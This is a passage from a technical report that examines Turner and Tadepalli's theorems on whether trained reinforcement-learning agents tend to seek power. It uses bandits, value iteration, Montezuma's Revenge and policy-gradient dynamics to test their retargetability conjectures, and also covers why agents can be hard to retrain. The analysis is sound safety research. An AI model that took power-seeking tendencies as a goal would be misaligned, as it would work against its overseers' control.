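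The full tendency takes more trials to appear when there are more alternatives. With a hundred arms, arm 1 in A and the rest in B, a majority for B still appears at trial 14, but the ninety-ninefold tendency takes 686 trials. At trial 28, training favours arm 1 whenever it is among the best 25, so a quarter of each orbit favours A. Each of the ninety-nine swaps fails on only 24 per cent of these A-favouring settings, which would weaken the tendency only a little if the swaps all produced different settings. But up to 25 swaps lead to the same B-favouring setting, which reduces the ratio of B-favouring to A-favouring settings to three to one.

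A bias towards the untried arms does no harm. If the four untried arms start with estimates above every possible reward, the agent tries them almost at once. The textbook chapter *Learning to Act* describes high starting estimates as a way of encouraging exploration, but notes that they can stay wrong for a long time in tasks with many states. In the five-armed bandit, the agent could not end training on arm 1 until it had tried all the others. Before trial 4, no reward function would lead it to favour arm 1, and afterwards only those that make arm 1 the best arm would do so.

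The bias can also be removed without changing the learner. In *The Simulator*, Simchowitz, Jamieson and Recht (2017) turn any bandit algorithm into a symmetric one by randomly shuffling the arms' labels, running the algorithm and translating its answer back. Applied to the biased learner, this would give each arm an equal chance of the head start. After six trials, the shuffled learner would find the best arm only 31 per cent of the time, no better than before, but no reward function would favour arm 1 and the conditions would hold.

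This works for a bandit because its arms differ only in their labels and rewards. If the ghost is one step away and the fruit is twenty steps away, swapping their labels doesn't make them equally easy to reach. Random starting weights also don't make a neural network's training symmetric, unless those weights and the way the network generalises favour no outcome on average.

### The finite-time conjecture

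In the bandit with a head start, the tendency appears once the learner is close enough to always choosing the best arm. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that this happens more generally. Let p_t be the decision function after t steps of training, and suppose that p_t(X | θ) approaches p(X | θ) for each θ, where p has the n-fold tendency. Under "rather mild conditions", they expect every p_t after some time T to have the tendency too. The conjecture assumes that the learner approaches such a function, which policy-gradient methods do not guarantee.

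The conjecture is true for a single orbit without ties. Because the orbit contains finitely many settings and none are ties, the smallest difference m between p(A | θ) and p(B | θ) across them is greater than zero. For each setting, there is a time after which p_t(A | θ) and p_t(B | θ) stay within less than m/2 of their limits. From then on, whichever is larger in the limit is also larger during training. T for the whole orbit can be the latest of these times.

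This argument fails when there are ties, because m is then zero. Suppose a learner converges to the Pac-Man satisficer from the earlier example, for which death and survival tie in four of the six arrangements and no arrangement favours death. The learner starts with a preference for death and loses it gradually, so that in the four tied arrangements the probability of death after t steps is 1/2 + 1/(2t). At every finite t, four arrangements favour death and two favour survival, so the tendency holds only in the limit.

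Even without ties, each orbit may need a different T, and there are infinitely many orbits. The bandit with fixed payouts avoids this problem because only the ranking of the arms matters. A gap of 0.001 between two rewards is as easy to detect after one pull as a gap of 10, so 28 trials are enough for every orbit of distinct positive rewards. Many other procedures take longer when the rewards are closer together.

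### Rewards that are nearly tied

Value iteration, which Turner and Tadepalli use to illustrate their conjecture, is one such procedure. It computes a policy from known rules by keeping a table of state values and repeatedly replacing each value with the best available sum of immediate reward and discounted next value:

V_{t+1}(s) = max over actions of [reward + γ · V_t(next state)]

Feinberg and Huang (2013), in *The Value Iteration Algorithm is Not Strongly Polynomial for Discounted Dynamic Programming*, give an example with three states. In the starting state, one action gives a single immediate reward and nothing afterwards. Another gives nothing at first and then 1 on every later step. With a discount factor of 1/2, this stream of later rewards is worth 1. The value table starts at zero, so after t + 1 updates the algorithm's estimate for the stream is 1 − 2⁻ᵗ. If the single reward is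 1 − 2⁻²⁰, the algorithm ranks it higher for the first twenty updates, although the stream is worth more. Moving the single reward closer to 1 makes this delay arbitrarily long.

A slow calculation for one reward function need not upset the count over an orbit. With a biased starting table, however, it can. In another of this report's own calculations, Pac-Man chooses among death, the cherry and the apple, each a state that he can never leave and that pays its reward on every step. The discount factor is again 1/2, and the table starts at 1 for death and 0 for each fruit. After t updates, the value of state x with reward r is

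V_t(x) = 2r(1 − 2⁻ᵗ) + 2⁻ᵗ · V₀(x)

After t updates, death's initial advantage has shrunk to 2⁻ᵗ. If all three rewards lie within 2⁻⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ of one another, death still has the highest value under all six arrangements. After twenty updates, this happens when the rewards differ by less than about half a millionth. The optimal policy for any three distinct rewards survives in four of the six arrangements, so the twofold tendency holds in the limit. But after any finite number of updates, some orbits still have death as the highest-valued option under every arrangement. With this starting table, the conjecture therefore fails if Θ contains every reward function with distinct values.

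Turner and Tadepalli hoped to show that the effect of a random starting table fades over time. In this example, a random table doesn't disrupt the tendency even at the start, as long as the starting values of all three states are drawn independently from the same distribution. The process is then symmetric, and the tendency holds after any number of updates.

Noise creates the same difficulty for agents that learn from experience. If an arm's payouts vary, one pull no longer reveals its average, and close competitors take many pulls to separate. Aronow, Kallus and Lopatto (2026), in *A positive resolution of the gap-entropy conjecture*, establish how many, up to constant factors. They consider arms with average rewards between 0 and 1, normally distributed noise of variance 1 and a single best arm. An algorithm that must find the best arm with probability at least 1 − δ on every such problem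 needs, on average over all labellings of the arms, a number of trials of order

H · (log(1/δ) + Ent), where H = Σ 1/Δᵢ²

Δᵢ is the gap between arm i and the best arm. Ent measures how widely the required effort is spread over gaps of different sizes, and is zero if all the gaps are on a similar scale. Yao, Zhao and Zhou (2026), in *Gap Entropy and Almost Instance-Wise Optimal Best-Arm Identification*, proved the same result concurrently and checked it with the proof assistant Lean. With five arms, H is 400 if the four gaps are all 0.1, and 40,000 if they are all 0.01. Because H grows without limit as the gaps shrink, no fixed number of trials can be enough for every reward function. Both papers exclude problems in which two arms tie for best.

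A symmetric learner has the tendency without identifying the best arm, so the number of trials needed to identify it matters only for a learner that has to overcome a bias. One such learner pulls five noisy arms equally often and, after T trials, gives up arm 1 only if the highest average beats arm 1's by more than T^(−1/4). This threshold shrinks to zero, though more slowly than the noise in the averages, so the learner eventually finds any unique best arm. After 10,000 trials, the threshold is 0.1. If the five true averages lie within 0.001 of one another, the learner keeps arm 1 more than 99 per cent of the time, whichever arm is best, and all 120 arrangements favour A. With more trials, that orbit would no longer favour A, but orbits with smaller gaps still would.

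### When one training length is enough

A single T exists if the rewards cannot get arbitrarily close. *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (Littman, Dean and Kaelbling, 2013; first published in 1995) considers tasks whose rewards and probabilities take a limited number of bits to write down. Any two policies that differ in value then differ by at least some minimum amount. This gives a number of updates after which value iteration is sure to have found an optimal policy. That number is polynomial in the number of states, actions and bits and in 1/(1 − γ). Computers store rewards with limited precision, so for value iteration on a given task a single T exists in practice, as long as ties do not interfere, though it may be much longer than anyone would train for.

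An agent reaches a nearly optimal policy sooner than an exactly optimal one, but that is not enough for the count. *Strong Polynomiality of the Value Iteration Algorithm for Computing Nearly Optimal Policies* (2020) bounds the time needed to get within a fixed distance of the best return, even where the time needed to find an exactly optimal policy can grow without limit. In the Pac-Man example with nearly equal rewards, an agent that always dies loses less than a millionth of the possible return, so it is nearly optimal even though it favours death under every arrangement.

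How often such cases arise depends on the rewards people use. If someone drew five rewards independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the best two would be within 0.01 of each other only about 5 per cent of the time. Near-ties would then affect few reward functions after reasonably long training. But designers often assign the same reward to many states. A sparse reward such as the score in Montezuma's Revenge is zero almost everywhere. When the best outcomes in A and B earn the same return, more training need not remove a bias towards A, because the learner gains nothing by switching to B.

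## Exploration: rewards the agent never finds

In the five-armed bandit, a single pull reveals an arm's reward. In many other tasks, an agent has to complete a long series of actions before it gets any reward, and random exploration may never produce that series. If a task requires choosing the right one of five actions ten times in a row, an agent acting at random succeeds about once in ten million attempts. With twenty such choices, it succeeds about once in 95 trillion attempts.

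A reward that the agent never reaches has no effect on training. Turner and Tadepalli imagine an agent in Montezuma's Revenge that gets a reward of 1 in the starting state and 0 everywhere else. Any reasonable algorithm will train it to stay there. If a designer swaps the rewards for the starting state and for finishing the game, an agent that never finishes during training receives only zeros, so the swap doesn't train it to finish. Language models trained by reinforcement learning face a similar limit, because they learn only from the answers they sample.

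### Four weights and one locked room

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores a temple full of traps. The first level has 24 rooms, and the first room contains a key that the player needs to open a door and leave. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) lists what the agent must do to reach the key: climb down a ladder, jump to a pole and then to a platform, climb down another ladder, jump over an enemy and climb a third ladder.

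Turner and Tadepalli replace the game's score with a reward for the items the agent holds at the end of an episode:

R = α₁ · keys + α₂ · swords + α₃ · torches + α₄ · amulets

Permuting this reward function means shuffling its four weights. A is the set of final screens the agent can reach without leaving the first room, and B is the set it can reach only by leaving that room.

An agent that stays can finish with the key or nothing, while an agent that leaves can finish with only a sword, only a torch or only an amulet. We can therefore swap the key's weight with that of any of these three items, and Turner and Tadepalli prove that an ideal maximiser has a threefold tendency to leave. Their proposition covers all weights, but its proof ends with a result for positive weights only. If designers could set a separate reward for every final screen, the guaranteed ratio would be the number of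 screens in B divided by the number in A, rounded down, which is far more than three.

Three is only a lower bound. Turner and Tadepalli note that an agent that leaves can also finish with both a sword and a key. If all the weights are positive, this pair is always worth more than the key alone, so a true maximiser leaves under all 24 arrangements of four different weights and has the tendency only trivially. An agent that can finish with just one item is more instructive. It stays under the six arrangements in which the key has the highest weight and leaves under the other eighteen.

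### Why DQN stays in the room

DQN (deep Q-network), an algorithm from 2015, trains a neural network to estimate the return from each action. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes takes a random one. DQN scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge in tests reported in *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nair, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015).

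Turner and Tadepalli infer from this score that DQN never gets the key. If so, it never leaves the first room or holds an item, so its reward is zero at every step, whatever the weights. Training is then the same under all 24 arrangements, and all of them favour staying.

The step from "never holds an item" to "trains identically" is a valid deduction, and one can extend it to algorithms that occasionally find an item. Let θ and θ′ be two arrangements of the weights, and let δ be the probability that a training run ever picks up an item. Start a run on each arrangement with the same random seed. The two runs are identical until the agent picks up an item, and if it never does, they produce the same policy. For any set of outcomes X,

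|P(X | θ) − P(X | θ′)| ≤ δ

Shuffling the weights can therefore reduce A's lead over B by at most 2δ. If 95 per cent of episodes end in A and 5 per cent in B, A leads by 90 percentage points. If one training run in a hundred finds an item, a shuffle can reduce that lead by at most 2 points, to 88.

The claim that DQN never gets the key is less secure, because it rests on test scores. Nair and colleagues tested each trained agent on 30 episodes. A score of zero shows that the trained policy did not get the key in those episodes, but the agent acts more randomly during training and may have found it then. Results for two related algorithms suggest this is possible. Gorila, a version of DQN that collects experience with a hundred copies of the agent at once, averaged 4.16 points in the same tests, so it must have earned a reward in some episodes. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic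 Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) reports that a modified DQN had seen two rooms after 50 million frames, which requires the key.

If most DQN runs find the key at least once, δ is close to 1 and the bound is useless. The conclusion that DQN stays is still probably right, because an agent that picks up the key once in millions of frames has little to learn from, and the sword, torch and amulet are further away. But the conclusion then depends on a judgement about how weak the training signal is, since the signal is no longer absent.

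Whether an agent can reach a reward depends on the environment and the starting state as well as the algorithm. When Nair and colleagues started the tests from positions that a human player had reached, DQN averaged 50 points and an agent acting at random averaged 25.

### Finding the sword

Turner and Tadepalli next suppose that an algorithm can explore the three rooms to the right of the first one, which contain a sword. They argue that if the trained agent stays in the first room, the key must be worth more than the sword, because otherwise the agent would have gone to get the sword. Swapping the two weights therefore makes it leave. This is a deduction about a hypothetical algorithm that reliably learns to get the more valuable item, and it leaves out the option of finishing with both.

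One swap guarantees only an even split, and the other swaps may not work. Suppose the key, sword, torch and amulet have weights of 4, 1, 3 and 2. Swapping the weights of the key and the torch lowers the key's to 3, which is still more than the sword's 1, so an agent that has never found the torch still stays.

The same reasoning applies to algorithms that explore more or less of the level. The table assumes that the four weights are positive and all different, and that the agent finishes with the single most valuable item it has learned to reach.

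| Items within reach | Arrangements favouring staying | Arrangements favouring leaving | Leaving for each one staying |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or only the key | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Key and sword | 12 | 12 | 1 |
| Key, sword and torch | 8 | 16 | 2 |
| All four | 6 | 18 | 3 |

In this simple model, each new kind of item found outside the room raises the ratio by one.

Turner and Tadepalli exclude equal and all-zero weights because shuffling them changes nothing, and they expect an agent trained without any reward signal to stay in the first room. Excluding these cases does not solve the problem for DQN, because if it never finds any item, every arrangement of the weights has the same effect on it as zero reward.

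Their expectation also depends on the algorithm. Some algorithms add an exploration bonus, an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states. In random network distillation (RND), the bonus is the error one network makes when predicting the output of another, fixed network. This error is usually larger in unfamiliar states. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) describes agents trained on this bonus without any reward from the game, including one run that explored 21 rooms. If an agent trained by an algorithm like this leaves the first room under zero reward, the zero reward function favours B and violates no condition.

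### Go-Explore and later methods

Turner and Tadepalli's example of a highly retargetable algorithm is Go-Explore, which Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) introduced in *First return, then explore*. It keeps an archive of the situations it has reached, grouping similar ones into cells. It repeatedly picks a cell, returns to it by restoring a saved state of the game, and takes random actions from there. This prevents it from losing the route to a promising place or straying on the way back. The search produces sequences of actions rather than a policy, so a second phase trains a network by starting it near the end of a successful sequence and moving the starting point back as the network improves.

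The trained policies averaged 43,791 points on Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 11,618 for the best earlier method and 4,753 for an average human player. When Ecoffet and colleagues defined the cells by the agent's position, room, level and keys, the average rose to 1,731,645, above the human record of 1.2 million. A version that returns to cells by following a learned policy instead of restoring saved states averaged 97,728. It is more relevant to agents outside simulators, where nobody can restore an earlier state.

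Later methods need less knowledge of the game. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) bases its exploration bonus on learning progress, and its agent made headway in Montezuma's Revenge within 20 million steps, while RND needed 50 million. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) runs many copies of the game with mostly random actions. When the player dies in one copy, that copy restarts from the surviving copy with the highest reward, or from the one in the least familiar state if there is a tie. After a second phase like Go-Explore's, the policies averaged 196,312 points on Montezuma's Revenge without game-specific cells, and the best run reached 263,111. They also averaged 101,972 on Pitfall!, where Go-Explore without game-specific cells had scored about 7,000.

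These scores show that current algorithms can find rewards far beyond the first room. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that Go-Explore would also explore well with the item-based reward, and that more impressive algorithms will generally be more retargetable.

### Does better exploration bring retargetability?

The conjecture is partly right, because training cannot steer an agent towards an outcome it never finds. Experiments that vary only the exploration method support this. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) tested Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, on Montezuma's Revenge. Rainbow did poorly when it explored by taking occasional random actions, but it consistently reached 2,500 points with any of several exploration bonuses. Bellemare and colleagues' agent saw 15 rooms with a bonus and two without.

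However, a high score can also come from features that suit one reward. With game-specific cells, Go-Explore is more likely to return to a cell if it holds more keys than any other cell at the same location. *TopoExplore* (2026) keeps a similar preference for keys in its Montezuma experiments. The search would still favour keys if the reward weights of the key and the sword were swapped so that swords were worth more. Keys also open doors, so in this game the bias may help the agent leave the first room. In a game where the bias kept the agent there, it could work against the flip condition.

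The item-based reward also creates an obstacle that the game's score does not. The game awards points for picking up a key, and the player keeps those points after using the key to open a door. Turner and Tadepalli's reward counts only the items held at the end, so the agent loses its only item when it opens the first door. If Mhammedi and Cohan's search were adapted to rank states by the items currently held, it would rank a player holding the key in the first room above one who had just used it to leave. A method that scores very highly on the ordinary game might therefore keep the player in the first room under many arrangements of the weights.

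Greater ability can also make the reward matter less. An agent good enough to collect every item would leave under all 24 arrangements. This agrees with the theorem's conclusion, but shuffling the weights could not switch the agent between staying and leaving. It would leave because it is competent at a task in which every good outcome lies outside the room.

### Training on permuted rewards

Nobody appears to have trained an algorithm on all the arrangements of these four weights and counted how often the agent leaves. The closest experiment is a robotics task in Ecoffet and colleagues' paper. A simulated arm has to pick up an object and put it on one of four shelves, two of which are behind latched doors. The arm gets a reward only when the object reaches the target shelf. The four targets give four reward functions that are permutations of one another and form a complete orbit.

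Go-Explore's search found a way to reach each of the four target shelves. In the second phase, Ecoffet and colleagues trained 50 policies per shelf, and 198 of the 200 learned to place the object reliably. If A is any one shelf and B is the other three, one reward function favours A and three favour B, as a threefold tendency requires. Changing which shelf was rewarded changed where the policies placed the object, even though the shelves with doors were harder to reach, so the training process did not need to be perfectly symmetric.

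Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard policy-gradient method, found no reward in five runs per shelf, each a billion frames long. With an exploration bonus, it still found none in ten runs per shelf, each two billion frames long. Whichever shelf held the reward, these agents had no reward to learn from, as Turner and Tadepalli suppose of DQN.

The test has two limitations. First, Go-Explore's cells recorded whether the object was on the target shelf and, for the shelves with doors, the positions of the door and latch, so the algorithm's inputs changed along with the reward. Second, no shelf leaves the agent with more options than another, so the experiment tests whether a reward can redirect training, not whether most rewards lead to power-seeking.

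Another approach is to explore without a reward. In *Exploration by Maximizing Rényi Entropy for Reward-Free RL Framework*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2020) first train an agent to visit as wide a range of states and actions as possible, then use the recorded data to compute a policy for any specified reward function. Because the agent collects the data before anyone chooses a reward, permuting the reward cannot affect which states the agent has explored. For tasks with finitely many states and actions, they prove that enough data will, with high probability, give a nearly optimal policy for any given reward function. This would be enough to flip the result when the best outcomes in A and B differ clearly in reward, but not when they are almost tied.

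The guarantee does not extend to large games, where the method relies on neural networks and the evidence is experimental. Zhang and colleagues report that, in several environments, their data led to good policies for reward functions chosen after exploration ended.

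## Path dependence: initial weights and early experience

An agent that can reach every reward may still behave the same way after a designer swaps those rewards. Training adjusts an existing policy, so the result can depend on the starting weights and on what the agent happens to do first.

This path dependence matters more for retargetability when all the runs start with the same bias. P(A | θ) averages over random seeds. If half the seeds start with a policy that favors the ghost and half with one that favors the cherry, the two biases cancel, and the reward can determine which outcome is more likely overall. If every run starts from a single network that almost always runs into the ghost, the biases don't cancel. Developers usually start all their training of a language model from one pretrained model, so the runs share any bias that model has.

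### How long it takes to overcome a bad start

This report's own calculation shows how strongly the delay depends on the starting policy. Suppose that a policy chooses between two actions and stores a separate softmax score θ(a) for each. Suppose also that training uses exact gradients: each update is the average over all the actions the agent might take, with no sampling noise. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give the update for each score. If the steps are small, it amounts to

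dθ(a)/dt = η · π(a) · (r(a) − r̄)

where η is the learning rate and r̄ is the average reward under the current policy. Let p be the probability of the better action and Δ the gap between the two rewards. The better action's score then rises at the rate ηΔp(1 − p), and the other score falls at the same rate. Let g = ln((1 − p)/p) be the log-odds against the better action. Because p(1 − p) = 1/(2 + 2 cosh g), the log-odds change at the rate

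dg/dt = −ηΔ / (1 + cosh g)

Integrating from the starting value of g down to zero gives the time until the better action has a probability of 50 per cent:

T = (g + sinh g) / (ηΔ)

The table measures time in units of 1/(ηΔ).

| Starting probability of the better action | Time to reach 50% | Probability after 100 units |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.6 | 99.4% |
| 1% | 54 | 98.8% |
| 0.1% | 506 | 0.12% |
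| 0.01% | 5,009 | 0.01% |

The delay is long because each update is proportional to the probability of the better action. When p is small, the delay is roughly 1/(2p) units, so an action that is ten times rarer takes about ten times longer to learn.

Suppose the two actions lead to the ghost and the cherry, and training stops after 100 units. If the agent initially chooses the cherry with a probability of 1 per cent, swapping the rewards switches it from death to survival. If that probability is 0.1 per cent, the agent dies more than 99.8 per cent of the time whichever outcome has the higher reward, and the flip condition fails. Training for 507 units would be enough to restore the condition for this reward gap, but a gap one tenth as large needs ten times as long. Nearly tied rewards therefore cause the same difficulty here as in the bandit with a head start.

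If half the runs start with the cherry at 0.1 per cent and the other half at 99.9 per cent, each run is as hard to redirect as before. But averaged over all the runs, the outcome with the higher reward leads by 0.04 percentage points after 100 units, so the flip condition holds. This would count as a success under the theorem, although the reward has almost no effect on any agent.

A shared start that blocks only some of the swaps can also reverse the count. Suppose Pac-Man has four fruits, and every run starts with a 79.98 per cent probability of death, 10 per cent for each of two fruits and 0.01 per cent for each of the other two. The orbit contains five reward functions, each giving 1 for one outcome and 0 for the rest. After 100 units of training, the agent favours a fruit if the reward is on either of the 10 per cent fruits, and death if it is on death or either of the 0.01 per cent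 fruits. The designer can redirect this agent, but three of the five reward functions favour death, and a fourfold tendency would allow only one.

### What exact gradients guarantee

Given unlimited time, exact gradient ascent can reach the best possible return from any of these starting policies. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019) proved this in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* for any MDP with finitely many states and actions, under three assumptions. The policy must store a separate softmax score for every action in every state, the learning rate must be at most (1 − γ)³/8, and training episodes must have some chance of beginning in each state. The last assumption excludes most games, which begin from one fixed position. The theorem gives no convergence rate, and Agarwal and colleagues conjectured that the time to converge could grow exponentially with quantities such as the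 number of states.

Mei and colleagues supplied a rate under the same assumption about starting states. For a bandit with rewards between 0 and 1, a single best action and a learning rate of 2/5, the expected reward after t updates falls short of the best by at most

5 / (c² · t)

where c is the lowest probability that the best action has at any point in training. If training starts from equal probabilities, c is at least one divided by the number of actions. With ten actions, the shortfall after 10,000 updates is then at most 0.05. If c is 0.001, the bound after 10,000 updates is 500, which says nothing about rewards that lie between 0 and 1.

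Their experiments show that the dependence on the starting policy is real and not just a weakness of the proof. In a bandit with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1, one run started with probabilities of 5, 1 and 94 per cent, and its policy was close to optimal after 100 updates. A second run started at 1, 5 and 94 per cent. It moved towards the second-best action first and needed more than 7,000 updates to move away from it. Under exact gradient ascent, actions differ only in their rewards and starting scores, so swapping the labels of the first two actions in the second run gives the first run's starting policy with those two rewards swapped. For this starting policy, swapping the two rewards therefore makes training take about seventy times longer.

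Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, call the mechanism self-trapping. At the start of the slow run, the average reward is about 0.15, so both good actions are far better than average. But the agent takes the second-best action five times as often as the best one, so the second-best action's score rises more than four times as fast. Even when the second-best action dominates, the bad action can keep the average reward below the second-best action's reward of 0.9, so the second-best action's score continues to rise. This cannot happen with only two actions, because the worse action is never better than average.

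Starting from equal probabilities does not always prevent long delays. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, constructed an MDP with at most three actions per state for which exact gradient ascent needs at least

(c₁/η) · |S|^(2^(c₂/(1 − γ)))

updates to bring the average shortfall in return down to 0.07. |S| is the number of states, and c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. Both the starting policy and the distribution of starting states are uniform. The result requires γ above 0.96, a learning rate below (1 − γ)²/5 and a number of states at least proportional to (1 − γ)⁻⁶.

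The construction is a chain in which learning at each main state has to wait for learning at earlier ones. The time a state needs is at least proportional to the 1.5th power of the time needed by the state two places before it. If one state took 1,000 updates and each time were exactly the 1.5th power of the earlier one, the states two, four and six places later would take about 32,000, 5.6 million and 13 billion updates.

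This result limits what asymptotic guarantees imply about retargetability, because a policy with no preference among actions may still take impractically long to find the best outcome. It does not show that such delays are common, because Li and colleagues designed the environment and its rewards to be difficult, and their theorem does not establish how many permutations of those rewards would make learning equally slow.

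### Committing to the wrong action

In practice, agents learn from the actions they take. When they do, the natural policy gradient, a popular way to speed up training, introduces a risk that further training cannot remove.

The natural policy gradient rescales each update so that an action's rarity no longer slows learning. With exact gradients, the log-odds in the two-action problem change at the constant rate ηΔ. Starting from 0.1 per cent, the better action reaches 50 per cent in 6.9 units, compared with 506 for the ordinary gradient. When the agent has to estimate the gradient from sampled actions, however, the method divides each update by the probability of the action taken, and a few early choices can determine the outcome.

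Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, demonstrated this with two arms, one that always gives a reward of 1 and one that always gives 0. They subtracted a baseline of −1 from the rewards, so that pulling either arm made the agent more likely to pull it again. They ran the agent 100 times at each of three step sizes, for 200 steps per run. From the smallest step size to the largest, 5, 14 and 22 per cent of the runs ended on the worse arm. They also proved that, with any fixed negative baseline, the agent has a positive probability of pulling the worse arm forever.

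The starting policy strongly affects this probability. By this report's calculation for the same bandit and baseline, with a step size of 0.5, an agent never tries the better arm in about 24 per cent of runs if it starts with equal probabilities, and in about 77 per cent if it starts with a 10 per cent chance of choosing that arm. The equal start is symmetric between the arms, so the resulting errors do not violate the retargetability conditions. If every run instead starts with the same arm at 90 per cent, training favours that arm whichever one gives more reward. Under exact gradients, longer training would eventually have reversed the result, but these agents have stopped collecting the data that could change it.

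Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, extended the result to any number of actions. With the sampled natural gradient and no baseline, the policy has a positive probability of settling entirely on any given action. The ordinary softmax gradient avoids this problem because further samples of an already likely action change its score very little. They also proved that some methods cannot both be certain to reach the best policy and have some chance of converging faster than 1/t. This applies to methods that commit to the best action no faster than to some worse one, provided that choosing the best action never leaves it less likely than choosing another action would.

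These proofs cover problems with one state, one best action and positive, noise-free rewards. Mei and colleagues suggest that the proofs also explain why PPO and related methods, which are derived from the natural gradient, can give very different results with different random seeds. That is plausible, but PPO also limits the size of each policy change, and Mei and colleagues leave the effect of such measures as an open question.

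Chung and colleagues also found premature commitment in a task with many states. Their agent started in one room of a ten-by-ten grid divided into four rooms. The adjacent rooms held goals worth 0.3 and 0.6, and the furthest room held a goal worth 1. With the lowest baseline, the agent settled on a policy that reached no goal within the time limit. The experimenters computed the exact value of each action and used it in the updates, so a lack of information about rewards did not cause this. Higher baselines gave better returns, though the policies did not fully converge.

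Several changes to training reduce the risk. For a bandit, Chung and colleagues proved that the natural gradient converges to the best arm if a separate sampling policy keeps trying every arm often enough and the updates correct for the difference between the two policies. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) shows that subtracting the policy's current expected reward can also ensure convergence. Developers can also run the training several times and keep the best agent. If each run failed independently 77 per cent of the time, the chance of all eighteen runs failing would be less than 1 per cent. A developer who always selects agents this way has a more retargetable process than one who trains only once, because the selection is part of the process that turns a reward function into a policy.

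*Small steps no more* (2025) proves that the ordinary softmax gradient converges to the best arm in the long run without any of these repairs. With sampled actions and bounded, noisy rewards, it converges with probability 1 at any constant learning rate, provided that no two arms have the same average reward. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends this result to scores computed from shared features, provided that those features meet certain conditions.

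But the guarantee applies only in the limit, and a million steps may not be enough to get close to it. *Small steps no more* also includes simulations with four arms and ten runs at each learning rate. At learning rates of 1 and 10, every run converged quickly. After a million steps, one run at a rate of 100 and three at a rate of 1,000 were still stuck on a worse arm, far from the best reward.

Smaller learning rates are safer but slower, and they must be very small when the top two rewards are close. *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) bounds the total reward that the agent misses when training starts from equal probabilities. The theorem permits a learning rate proportional to the square of the gap between the best reward and the next, so shrinking that gap from 0.1 to 0.01 means cutting the learning rate by a factor of 100. Lattimore's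 earlier lower bound for the continuous-time version indicates that the square is necessary.

### Networks that become harder to retrain

In the bandits above, training changes what the policy prefers but not how well it can learn. Training a neural network can change both.

Mei and Osband tested how well a network recovers from a bad start on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The network had two hidden layers of 100 units each. For each image, it chose one of ten digits and received a reward of 1 if the choice was correct. They first trained the network to give the same digit for every image, for between 1 and 10,000 steps, and then trained it on the real rewards for 10,000 steps with REINFORCE. The longer the first phase lasted, the more errors the network still made at the end, averaged over 100 runs at each length.

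The experiment resembles a shared pretrained start, because the reward and training budget stayed the same and only the preparation differed. The result may reflect a strong preference for the old answer, a reduced ability to learn, or both, and the experiment does not separate these effects.

Mei and Osband's remedy multiplies each action's contribution to the update by a factor that depends on how much better than average the action is and how unlikely the policy was to take it. Rare good actions keep much of their influence, while rare bad ones have almost none. With this change, the final error on MNIST hardly depended on how long the network had been trained on the fixed answer.

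Their proof of convergence, however, requires separate scores for each state. In a counterexample, one shared weight sets the probability of an action in two equally likely states, and the action pays 10 in one and −100 in the other. Training with the ordinary gradient reduces this probability to zero. With the modified gradient, it can settle at about 12 per cent, where the agent loses an average of 5.2 per episode, because the modified gradient underweights the rare large loss.

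A deep reinforcement-learning agent can get a bad start even when no one has deliberately set one up. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes agents that overfit their earliest experience and then learn less from what comes later. It proposes resetting the last few layers of the network to new random weights at regular intervals while keeping the replay buffer, the store of past experience from which the agent learns. The agent loses what those layers had learned but can relearn it from the full range of its data. The paper reports that resets improved performance across several algorithms and types of task.

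The bias matters more for retargetability if early experience is similar in every run. In Montezuma's Revenge, all agents begin in the first room, so overfitting to early data could make them more likely to stay there, whatever the seed.

*Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the term "capacity loss" for the decline in a network's ability to fit new targets as it learns many in turn. Reinforcement learning is prone to it because the targets change with the policy, even when the reward function stays fixed.

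*Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) demonstrates the effect outside reinforcement learning, using thousands of successive classification tasks built from the ImageNet collection of photographs. Standard deep-learning methods lost much of their plasticity, or ability to keep learning. The paper's remedy, continual backpropagation, resets a few selected units at a time throughout training. It preserved plasticity in the classification experiments and in a preliminary reinforcement-learning experiment.

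Work cited in *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) variously attributes the problem to units that have become dormant, changes in the curvature of the loss, and a collapse in the network's spectrum, which roughly means that the network can change in fewer independent directions.

### Retraining an agent and training a new one

A network that has lost plasticity adapts poorly to new rewards, whichever outcome they favour. If a developer trains it on one reward function and then on a permuted version, it may continue to pursue the outcome that the first function favoured. This does not violate the retargetability conditions for training from scratch, because those conditions compare separate runs.

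The two-action calculation shows that retraining an agent on swapped rewards can give very different results from training a new one. The log-odds change at a speed that depends on their size and not on their direction, so undoing a preference takes exactly as long as creating it. An agent that starts with equal probabilities and trains for 506 units of time takes the better action 99.9 per cent of the time. If the developer then swaps the rewards, the agent needs another 506 units to return to 50 per cent. Halfway through that retraining, it still takes the old action 99.8 per cent of the time. A new agent trained on the swapped rewards would prefer the other action from its first update.

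A failed attempt to retrain an agent is therefore weak evidence that training from scratch is not retargetable. Successful retraining can also make training from scratch look more retargetable than it is. For example, an agent that has already trained on the score in Montezuma's Revenge may know how to leave the first room. Retraining could then teach it to fetch the sword, even if a new agent with the same reward would never find the sword.

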